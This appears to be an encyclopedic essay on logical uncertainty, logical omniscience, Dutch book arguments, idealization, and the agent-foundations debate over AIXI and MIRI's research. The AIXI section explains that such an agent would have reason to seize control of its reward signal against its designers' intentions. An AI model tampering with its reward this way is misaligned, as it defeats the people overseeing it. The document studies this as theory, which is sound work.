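# Logical uncertainty and bounded reasoning: what models of ideal agents can and cannot justify

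## Ideal reasoners and the assumption of logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of what it believes. Most mathematical theories of rational belief and choice make this assumption, usually implicitly. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use these theories to describe how an ideal agent would think and act. No person or machine satisfies the assumption, because working out consequences takes time and memory. Real reasoners instead have logical uncertainty, which means they are unsure whether a sentence is true even though the answer follows from what they know, because they have not worked it out. How far a theory of ideal agents applies to real ones depends in large part on how much of it still holds for reasoners with logical uncertainty.

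### Credences and choices

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who flips a fair coin and covers it before looking will normally have credence 0.5 in "the coin shows heads". A set of credences is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states those laws for sentences as three conditions, where P(A) stands for the credence in sentence A:

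1. P(A) lies between 0 and 1.
2. If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A tautology is a sentence that is true no matter which of its parts are true or false, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Some authors extend the requirement of credence 1 from tautologies to all logical truths, including those that depend on words like "all" and "some".

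Credences guide action through utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The ideal agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia traces the dominance of this view in economics to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of the 1940s, and credits the statistician Leonard Savage (1954) with the case for treating the probabilities as personal degrees of belief. When the sums are small, an agent with credence 0.5 in heads values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents, and will buy it for less or sell it for more.

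### From the probability laws to certainty about theorems

None of the three conditions mentions mathematics or computing, but logical omniscience follows from them in two steps.

Suppose B follows logically from A. Then A and not-B are incompatible, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B), and that sum cannot exceed 1. Since "B or not-B" is a tautology, and B and not-B are incompatible, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). Substituting gives P(A) ≤ P(B). A coherent agent therefore never gives a consequence less credence than its premise.

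Let A be the conjunction of the axioms used in a proof, and let T be the theorem it proves. If the agent is certain of the axioms, then 1 = P(A) ≤ P(T), so P(T) = 1. The agent must therefore be certain of T, however long the shortest proof of T is.

Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier sentences, so a computer can check it. A computer with enough time and memory could also calculate whether the sentence "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7" is true. The steps of that calculation amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic of either the sentence or its negation. A coherent agent who is certain of the axioms must therefore have credence 1 or 0 in the sentence.

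A sensible person who hasn't computed a distant digit of π gives a probability of about 0.1 that it is a 7, because there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) endorses this answer for distant digits, assuming that no efficient way of guessing them exists. It also shows that the answer conflicts with the laws of probability, using the 87,653rd digit, which an ordinary computer can find quickly. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who keeps coherent credences and revises them on evidence by the rules of probability) must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

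The person with the covered coin, by contrast, has empirical uncertainty, because they cannot work out how the coin landed from what they already know, however long they think. Coherence permits a credence of 0.5, and looking at the coin changes it. The formula for revising a credence in H on learning E is P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E). If E is a theorem, an ideal Bayesian already has P(E) = 1, and P(H and E) equals P(H), so conditioning on E leaves the credence in H unchanged.

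### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability laws comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated credences as betting prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's credences, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its supplement on Bayesian epistemology, gives a simple case in which an agent has credence 0.51 in a sentence and 0.51 in its negation. The agent will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each, $1.02 in all, and exactly one of the tickets will pay. The agent loses two cents whether or not the sentence is true, so the bookmaker needs no information about it.

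Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the general form. The agent announces credences P(α₁), …, P(αₖ), and the bookmaker chooses a stake σᵢ for each sentence, negative if the bet is to run the other way. Let v(αᵢ) be 1 if αᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. There is a Dutch book if the bookmaker can find stakes for which

Σ σᵢ (P(αᵢ) − v(αᵢ)) < 0

under every possible assignment v of truth and falsehood. De Finetti proved that no such stakes exist exactly when the credences are coherent.

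The Dutch book argument counts against the sensible answer about π more than it should. Suppose the agent has credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits. Because these credences add up to 1, a bookmaker who knows no more about π than the agent does cannot turn them into a sure profit. But suppose the bookmaker has calculated the digit, and it is a 3. The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The agent pays 10 cents, a fair price at a credence of 0.1, and loses it. If the digit had been a 7, the bookmaker would have bought that ticket from the agent for 10 cents and collected a dollar, leaving the agent 90 cents down. Either bet alone is a Dutch book, because the digit is the same in every assignment consistent with arithmetic and so the agent loses in all of them.

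To exploit the reasoner, then, the bookmaker has to know the digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, think this makes the standard argument implausibly strong, because the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. The coin example supports them, since a bookmaker who has peeked at the coin can also take money from someone with credence 0.5 in heads, and nobody calls the loser irrational. The standard argument treats the two losses differently only because "whatever happens" includes the coin landing the other way but not π having different digits. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) adopts Ian Hacking's suggestion that the phrase should cover every case the agent has not yet ruled out. This is one of several proposals for dropping the assumption of logical omniscience.

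Pettigrew also discusses an argument by James Joyce that does not rely on bets. On this argument, credences are irrational if some alternative set is more accurate in every possible case. If the digit is a 3, credence 0 in "it is a 7" is more accurate than 0.1 in every case consistent with arithmetic, and the same doubt arises about which cases should count.

Weakening the condition to require certainty only about tautologies doesn't help much. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student who has just learned to use truth tables and sees Peirce's law, "((p → q) → p) → p", for the first time. Because the law is a tautology, even the weaker condition requires the student to be certain of it immediately. But it is surely not irrational for the student to begin in doubt and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. An agent with two credences of 0.51 could find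 the fault by examining its own opinions, whereas the student and the person with a credence of 0.1 about π just haven't finished working out the answer.

### Why no physical agent can comply

A machine can work out all the logical relations among sentences if there are only a handful of them, although incoherence can be hard to see even then. Finger describes a doctor who thinks that a disease requires at least two of three genes, and whose data show each gene in 60% of patients. Each figure looks harmless on its own, but the hypothesis implies an average of at least two genes per patient, and the data give an average of 1.8. A bookmaker can buy from the doctor, at 60 cents each, a $1 ticket on each gene, and sell the doctor, at $1 each, a $1 ticket on each of the three claims that at least one gene of a given pair is present. The doctor loses either 20 cents or $1.20, depending on how many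 of the genes the patient has.

Three genes give eight combinations of present and absent, and one can go through them by hand. The number doubles with each further sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts Christopher Cherniak's calculation for 140 logically independent beliefs, which yields about 1.4 × 10^42 items to check, some 20 billion years of work for an extremely fast supercomputer. (The article describes the items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; the figure is the number of rows in the truth table.)

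Going through every row is a crude method. Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that checking the coherence of credences is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be verified in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP.

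Their proof restates another hard problem as a question about credences. The problem is to decide whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. For each point, the proof assigns credence 1/3 to each of the sentences "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue". It assigns credence 1 to the sentences which say that no point has two colours and no linked pair shares one. These credences are coherent exactly when a colouring exists, so a fast test for coherence would be a fast test for colourability, which is itself NP-complete. Every sentence in the construction, like the doctor's, has at most two parts joined by "or". Ordinary consistency checking runs in polynomial time for sentences that simple, so the probabilities make the problem hard.

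NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found families of sentences for which a fast method exists. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that checks confined to a small, fixed number of sentences at a time also run in polynomial time, so a bounded agent, one with limited computing time and memory, can be coherent up to some level. A program can even be perfectly coherent about propositional sentences with little computation, by picking a single assignment of truth and falsehood and giving credence 1 to every sentence that is true under it. But the program would then be certain of things it has no evidence for, such as how an unseen coin landed. The hard task is to check whether credences that express reasonable opinions are coherent.

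Truth in arithmetic is undecidable, meaning that no program can take any sentence about whole numbers and always halt with the right answer about whether it is true. Provability in Peano arithmetic is also undecidable, and a slightly stronger result rules out any program that computes coherent credences for all arithmetical sentences and gives the Peano axioms credence 1. Such a program would give credence 1 to everything the axioms prove and 0 to everything they refute. Checking whether each credence is above one half would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no program that always halts can do this if the axioms are consistent. Faster hardware would not remove this limit. In contrast, a finite calculation would settle the digit of π, so the only obstacle there is the amount of computation.

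### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) used it as an example of a conjecture that leaves students of mathematics uncertain despite "quite a bit of evidence".

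On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein separately checked the proof and found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

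An ideal Bayesian who accepted those axioms and Lean's rules of inference would have had credence 1 in the hypothesis in 1859, on first understanding it. Neither the evidence gathered over the next 167 years nor the proof would have changed that credence. Any mathematician, including Riemann, who accepted the same principles and was 90% confident before the proof was incoherent by this standard. A bookmaker who had the proof could have bought a $1 ticket on the hypothesis from such a person for 90 cents and been sure of a 10-cent profit, though no such bookmaker existed.

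### Why agent foundations is concerned with the assumption

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they should reason. Much of the work comes from people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, including Garrabrant and his co-authors, who wrote their 2017 paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The field took its basic model of an agent, including the assumption of logical omniscience, from the theories of credence and expected utility described above. Many researchers defend the idealization as a useful first step.

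The assumption of logical omniscience causes particular trouble in this field because many of the field's questions are logical. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, determined by the code just as the digits of π are determined by its definition. An agent is uncertain about such a fact when it wonders whether a program it is about to launch will behave as intended, how another program will respond to an offer, or what its own source code will lead it to decide next. A logically omniscient agent would know all these answers without running or studying the programs. An engineer, or an AI system checking another system's code, needs some credence before the analysis is finished, but the laws of probability allow only the 0 or 1 that the finished analysis would give.

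## Why theorists study agents with unlimited computing power

Theorists assume that agents are logically omniscient because this simplifies hard problems and because many of them expect to remove the assumption later. They know that no real agent is logically omniscient, just as physicists know that no surface is free of friction. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how they use the ideal agent. Some treat it as a simplified description of real agents, others treat it as a standard of perfect rationality, and AI researchers also use it as a first step towards designing a machine.

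### Galilean idealization

In a 1985 paper the philosopher Ernan McMullin named one method of simplification after Galileo. A Galilean idealization is a deliberate simplification that makes a model tractable, and that the modeller intends to remove or correct for later. A block sliding down a slope is a simple example. Someone who ignores friction can calculate that the block accelerates at

a = g sin θ

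where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. On a slope of 30° this gives 4.9 metres per second squared. Putting friction back changes the formula to

a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ)

where μ measures how strongly the two surfaces grip each other. If μ is 0.05, the answer falls to about 4.5, and the smaller μ is, the closer the answer comes to 4.9. But if μ is above 0.58, a block at rest on this slope will not start to slide at all. The corrected formula therefore gives a better number, and it also shows for which surfaces the frictionless model is good enough.

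In *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, Bakshi (2022) quotes McMullin's distinction between causal and construct idealization. Causal idealization simplifies a situation by removing some of its causes, either in an experiment or in thought. The frictionless plane is an example, and it reflects Galileo's idea that one should study causes separately before combining them. Construct idealization simplifies how the model represents the object itself, for example by treating gas molecules as points without size.

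Models of ideal agents usually combine construct idealization, which changes the agent, with causal idealization, which changes the agent's circumstances. Unlimited computing power is an example of the first, and placing the agent alone in a small world with known rules is an example of the second. The distinction matters when testing a result, because a theorem about an unbounded agent in a simple game may hold in a complicated world but fail for a bounded agent, or vice versa.

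De-idealization means putting an omitted factor back into a model and checking whether the result still holds. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) gives the example of Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld put relativity back a few years later. His version predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it agreed with Bohr's for electrons moving much more slowly than light. McMullin thought this kind of success was evidence that the original model had captured something real, because otherwise there would be no reason for the additions to work.

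Some philosophers think this is too strict a requirement. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization* (2019), question the assumption that scientists can simply reverse an idealization. Scientists tend to start from a simple model rather than remove details from a complete description of the world, so they have no such description to go back to. Angela Potochnik goes further and argues that scientists often don't try to eliminate idealizations or control their influence.

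Luo and Chua reply that a model can be checked against another that is only somewhat more realistic. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and it ignores both the size of the molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation puts these back as two constants, a and b:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

This equation is still an idealization because it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it shows that the simpler law works well at low pressure and high temperature. By the same standard, theorists could justify a result about a logically omniscient agent without a complete model of a brain or a computer. It would be enough to show that the result holds approximately for some agent with limited computing power, and to say how limited the agent can be before the result fails.

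An idealization can also fail the check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists omniscient agents beside frictionless planes as standard idealizations. It also describes Ronald Laymon's condition that a real system's behaviour should get closer to the ideal behaviour as the system gets closer to the ideal. Some physical systems violate this condition because they behave differently at the limit than anywhere near it. Bounded agents can violate it too, since an agent that copies one feature of an ideal reasoner may do worse than an agent that copies none.

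### Models that nobody plans to correct

A minimal model is a very simple model that nobody intends to correct. Physicists use such models to explain why very different substances behave alike during phase changes. Adding molecular detail would not improve the explanation, because the substances behave alike despite differing in those details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether a model can explain something in this way if the two share no features.

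A theorist who offers the ideal agent as a minimal model has to show that agents with very different computing limits all behave alike in the respect that matters, but does not have to say how those limits could be added to the model. Such agents may be alike in some behaviour, such as acquiring resources that are useful for almost any goal. But no bounded agent has credence 1 in every theorem, so this justification clearly does not extend to that feature of the ideal agent.

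Idealization isn't by itself an objection to a model. In *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of a 2023 book by Daniel Greco, Thorstad draws the lesson that a critic should name the omitted factor and argue that it matters for the question at hand. Greco also gives cases in which a more realistic assumption makes a model worse. For example, game theorists often assume common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Some find this unrealistic and assume that the series stops after a few levels. By at least one common measure of complexity, this gives the agents a more complicated state of mind than the endless series does.

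Logical omniscience is a reasonable assumption for some questions but not for others. A buyer's ignorance of distant digits of π makes no difference in a model of how they react to a small change in price. But if a model is meant to explain how an agent decides whether to trust a proof, or a program it has not run, assuming omniscience removes what the model is meant to explain.

### Two senses of "ideal agent"

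*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". A descriptive idealization is a simplifying assumption, like the frictionless plane. A normative idealization concerns perfect rationality, the standard for judging real thinkers. A physicist who uses a frictionless plane does not think that real surfaces ought to have less friction, but many philosophers who study logically omniscient believers do think that real believers fall short of what rationality requires.

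The two uses need different defences. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, defends the descriptive use. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, commonly represents people as knowing every logical truth. Yap argues that calling this unrealistic is like complaining about frictionless planes, because such a model suits some phenomena and not others. On this view, a model fails if real agents behave differently in the respects it is meant to capture. Defending one therefore requires evidence about real agents, or a version of the model that relaxes the idealization.

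A normative ideal can be correct even if everyone falls short of it. Its defender still needs an argument that the standard is correct, such as the Dutch book argument, and an account of how it applies to agents who cannot meet it. Carr offers such an account by analogy with library rules, which tell borrowers to return books on time, to pay a fine if a book is late, and to answer the collection agency if the fine is unpaid. A borrower whose book is late can no longer follow the first rule, but the second still applies. Similarly, thinkers ought never to forget evidence, but those who have forgotten some ought to have credences that fit the evidence they remember. Carr thinks that both rules about evidence belong to one scale of better and worse, and that they differ only in which human limits they take as given.

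Carr argues that the top of the scale is worth studying, even though nobody can reach it, because the lower parts depend on convention. Her example is Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Someone who jumps from the axioms of arithmetic to this theorem in one step has made a valid inference, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr thinks this is because people need to trust one another's reasoning, so they agree on a small set of steps that everybody can follow, though a different set might have worked just as well. A perfect reasoner doesn't need such an agreement and can use every valid step.

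*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) disputes this. It argues that anyone who wants robust norms must use the methods of non-ideal epistemology to confirm that the central results about ideal thinkers also hold in other settings. That seems right for any norm meant to guide a real agent. Carr herself accepts that getting closer to the ideal is not always an improvement, so an account of perfect rationality does not by itself tell a bounded agent what to do.

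People can easily move from one sense of "ideal" to the other without noticing. For example, the claim that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility is about future machines. An argument that a perfectly rational agent would maximize expected utility supports that claim only if there is also a reason to think those machines will be close to perfectly rational. That reason might come from how developers train them or from competition between systems, but not from the theory of rationality.

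### Unbounded analysis and the example of chess

Researchers in agent foundations also use ideal agents for unbounded analysis, which is closer to engineering. It means solving a problem for a computer with unlimited power before looking for a feasible solution. Its advocates usually explain it with the history of computer chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe argued correctly that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, so a machine can carry out the steps, as in Charles Babbage's designs for a calculating machine. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's choices are unpredictable. Poe thought this amounted to a mathematical proof that a mind was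 controlling the Turk.

Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess shows what Poe had missed. A game of chess cannot go on for ever, because it is drawn after a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move. A computer with no limits on time or memory could therefore list every possible continuation of a game. It would first mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw, and then work backwards:

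1. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
2. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
3. Otherwise it is a draw.

Repeating this back to the opening gives a perfect move in every position, whatever the opponent replies. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games, which is too many for any real computer to work through. He suggested a feasible method, in which the computer looks only some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting the pieces on each side.

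It took another 47 years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Programmers first needed several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Advocates of unbounded analysis draw two lessons from this history. The first is that a practical solution may come decades after an unbounded one. The second is that Poe, who lacked even the unbounded solution, did not understand what kind of work playing chess involves and could not have begun to design a program.

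### When the central premise holds

The argument rests on the premise that if people cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power, they cannot solve it with finite computing power either. For a problem like chess, this is almost trivially true. Any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one and gives the same output, so a solution that works with finite computing power also works with unlimited computing power.

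The premise can fail when other parties also gain the extra computing power. Two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over a line that anybody can listen to, and much of the internet's security depends on this. As far as anyone knows, the method works because eavesdroppers have limited computing power. An eavesdropper with unlimited power could try every possibility and recover the key, so the problem can be solved in practice but not when everyone is unbounded. A similar problem arises for agents that have to predict each other, since each would need to be more powerful than the other.

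Unlimited computing power makes some problems disappear, so an agent that has it is a poor model for studying them. Logical uncertainty is one such problem. An agent that can instantly compute any digit of π has no need to assign a credence of 0.1 to each possible value. It can just calculate the digit, which teaches us nothing about how to reason before the calculation is finished. To study logical uncertainty, a theorist has to keep some limit on the reasoner and idealize other things.

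People can also have a solution without understanding it. The premise implies that a working program for a small computer is also a solution for a large one, but not that anyone must write down a clear unbounded solution first. Evolution produced human reasoning without a specification, and developers produce language models by training very large networks on text, without starting from a theory of how to write a good essay. Poe's example therefore supports unbounded analysis best for systems that people design step by step. For trained systems, the argument for unbounded analysis has to be that engineers need the theory to know what they have built.

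### How unbounded analysis goes wrong

Advocates of the method warn that it can fail in several ways. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that running it would have exposed may go unnoticed. The theorist may also simplify away the hard part of the problem. Suppose the aim is to describe an agent that builds a successor with the same goals. An agent can simulate its successor exactly only if it has more computing power than the successor, so every generation would have to be weaker than the one before. The real difficulty is to trust a successor without knowing everything it will do, and a theorist who assumes unlimited computing power may be tempted to leave this out by letting the agent run the simulation. Advocates treat a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign, and their remedy is to state exactly what was left out and make it a new requirement on the solution.

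Another failure is to hide the hard part in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. Suppose a chess program's design says that the machine should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". A programmer could write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, but not the code that calculates goodness. Giving the quantity a Greek letter would make the design look more precise without helping the programmer. The advocates recommend testing whether one could write out the whole program for an imaginary computer of unlimited size, as one can with Shannon's procedure.

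### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he first described in 2000, is the model case of an unbounded agent with a complete definition. At each step AIXI chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its aim is to collect as much total reward as it can. AIXI does not know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could be generating what it sees. Each program q has a weight of

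2^(−ℓ(q))

where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more. AIXI discards the programs that do not fit what it has observed so far and uses the weights of the rest to predict what will happen next. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had proposed this way of predicting in the 1960s, and it is known as Solomonoff induction.

Suppose an agent has seen the sequence 1, 1, 1, and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and always prints 1. The other is 20 bits long and switches to 0 after the third 1. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the agent assigns a probability of about 0.999 to another 1.

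AIXI then plans in much the same way as Shannon's chess player. It goes through every possible sequence of actions and observations up to some final step and works backwards. The chess player assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible observations, using its weights. AIXI has empirical uncertainty, because it does not know which program describes its environment, but it has no logical uncertainty, because it always knows what a given program would output. No computer, however large, can run AIXI exactly, because no program can always determine whether another program will eventually produce an output or run for ever.

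AIXI is defined precisely enough that people can work out its flaws without building it. It pursues its reward signal, so if it could seize control of that signal, it would have reason to do so instead of doing what its designers wanted the reward to encourage. Advocates of unbounded analysis regard this as the first time anyone could show exactly how a fully specified agent would depart from its designers' intentions.

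The definition also treats AIXI as separate from the world it acts on, receiving only observations and rewards and sending out only actions. The programs that AIXI considers do not include the computation that makes its own choices, so it cannot properly represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on its own head would end that computation. One could add a term for "the effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware", but this doesn't solve the problem unless somebody says how to calculate it. The method's advocates believe that nobody has a solution for an agent that is part of its environment, even assuming unlimited computing power.

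### The dispute over highly reliable agent design

In a research agenda first circulated in 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for working on problems like these before anyone builds very capable AI. They gave the name "highly reliable agent design" to the study of how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, handle logical uncertainty and reason about its successors. They thought developers could hardly be confident in how a very capable system would behave if they had no theory of the reasoning it was supposed to do.

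The most detailed criticism came in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI. Dewey found MIRI's reasons hard to pin down, even after his organisation had spent more than 100 hours trying to write them out. The version he thought strongest begins with the claim that advanced AI will have enormous effects and that people may be unable to intervene after a certain point. Without a good account of how such a system should reason, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Designers should therefore begin with fundamental understanding.

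Dewey agreed that AI could have such effects, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying. But he doubted whether better theories of the same kind would apply to real systems. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He also expected early advanced AI to resemble the machine learning of the time, which researchers had found very hard to describe in such terms.

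Dewey also cited outside opinion. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own technical advisers, to assess five of the institute's papers. Some reviewers found individual work impressive, especially a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. From the reviews overall, Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work, though it called this conclusion "particularly tentative". The group was small, and reviewers can judge the quality of a proof more easily than its usefulness for machines that do not exist yet. Dewey noted that the institute's work on decision theory had few supporters among professional philosophers, though he thought it was good philosophy.

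Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after considering other research, mainly the idea of training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He thought this approach fit well with existing methods and could catch problems that theorists had failed to foresee. These figures are one person's judgement. Dewey still favoured supporting some of the research, because few others would fund it and he thought a 10% chance of its being very useful was enough to justify doing so.

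Soares replied in the same year. He wanted to replace "even minor mistakes" with the claim that many early design choices look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared this to the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision was still causing security flaws decades later. He also said that a serious flaw was more likely to produce a system that did not work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but could not correct, than to cause a catastrophe.

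Soares said that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face logical uncertainty as well as ordinary uncertainty about the facts. He expected a good theory of it to be useful in the way Bayesian probability is useful in machine learning. He attributed AIXI's limited influence to its combining ideas the field already had. This is plausible, but it does not supply the example Dewey had asked for. Soares's examples of useful basic theory were the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, none of whom gave a complete description of an agent.

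### Is there a simple theory of rationality?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned an assumption behind the programme, which he called "realism about rationality". This is roughly the belief that intelligence and rational thought have a simple and powerful theory, as the motion of the planets does. A reader using the name Villiam defended the assumption with a story about two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets move in circles and the other that nature is too messy for any rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the right law.

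Ngo answered that the story depends on its subject being astronomy. If the question were what makes people happy, or which new companies will succeed, the group that experiments and collects rules of thumb would make progress, while the other group might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. The disagreement is therefore about which subjects the study of agents resembles, and examples of successful theories in physics or computing cannot settle it.

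Language models support Dewey's and Ngo's side on one point. Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training them on human text and feedback, much as Dewey expected, not by deriving them from a theory of ideal agents. Whether the models support his hopes for alignment is less clear. He wanted to train systems whose individual steps of reasoning people would endorse, but developers now also reward models for correct final answers, whatever reasoning produced them. The advocates' question of how to know what such a system will do in a new situation is still open.

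In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) again defended the theoretical approach. The field studies a real phenomenon, agents, with almost entirely mathematical methods, so he described it as neither ordinary science nor ordinary mathematics. He found it hard to think of an experiment that would help, because powerful agents did not exist yet and would be dangerous to create, and existing models did not show the behaviour he wanted to understand. He thought that researchers already had enough information about agents but did not understand it. He compared the field to the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

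An anonymous commenter replied that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the many that did not. The theory of computation might be one of those few. The commenter added that researchers can already test their ideas on two kinds of partly agent-like system, humans and current AI models. If a theory doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first very powerful AI. This objection has become stronger since 2025, because companies now use language models as agents for long tasks with little supervision.

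Altair had written that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two other commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and that his practical work came later. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The correction partly supports Altair, because a theory with no practical aim became the basis of a technology, but it also means that Turing is a poor example of someone doing what Altair does.

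A commenter, aysja, objected to the claim that theory without experiments almost always fails, and listed Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines among the successes. The anonymous critic answered that the scientific theories on the list had lasted because experimenters later tested them. Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he intends to apply his theory once he has one. After a little over three years he did not have one yet, so there was nothing to test. His reply was a fair answer to the charge of ignoring evidence, but the field's usefulness was still only expected, as it had been in Dewey's estimate eight years earlier.

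Ngo joined the same discussion some weeks later and said he had changed his position "dramatically". He now endorsed something very close to the realism about rationality he had criticised, and thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also quoted with approval a reader called Kaarel, who described the study of thinking as a broad field that includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Pascal's on probability. Kaarel did not expect a single final theory of agents to emerge from it.

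Cole Wyeth, another commenter, reported evidence of the kind the critics had asked for. Wyeth had predicted that language models, without special training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs, and tests apparently confirmed this. In separate work, Peter Bloem found that training a model first on a similar artificial task improved its later predictions of text. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". If it holds up, Solomonoff's idealization from the 1960s describes something about how language models predict. That would not show that they choose actions to maximize reward, as AIXI does.

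## Probabilities for sentences not yet proved

A theory of credence for agents who are not logically omniscient has to let them be unsure of a theorem before they have proved it. The difficulty is to weaken the laws of probability enough to allow for unfinished calculations while still ruling out bad reasoning. If the theory dropped the laws entirely, any set of credences would be acceptable, including 0.9 in each of the ten possible values of a digit of π. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried several ways of weakening the laws since the 1960s.

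### Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking considered a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the standard theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. The person's credence in B must then be at least as high as their credence in A only if they know that "A and not-B" is false.

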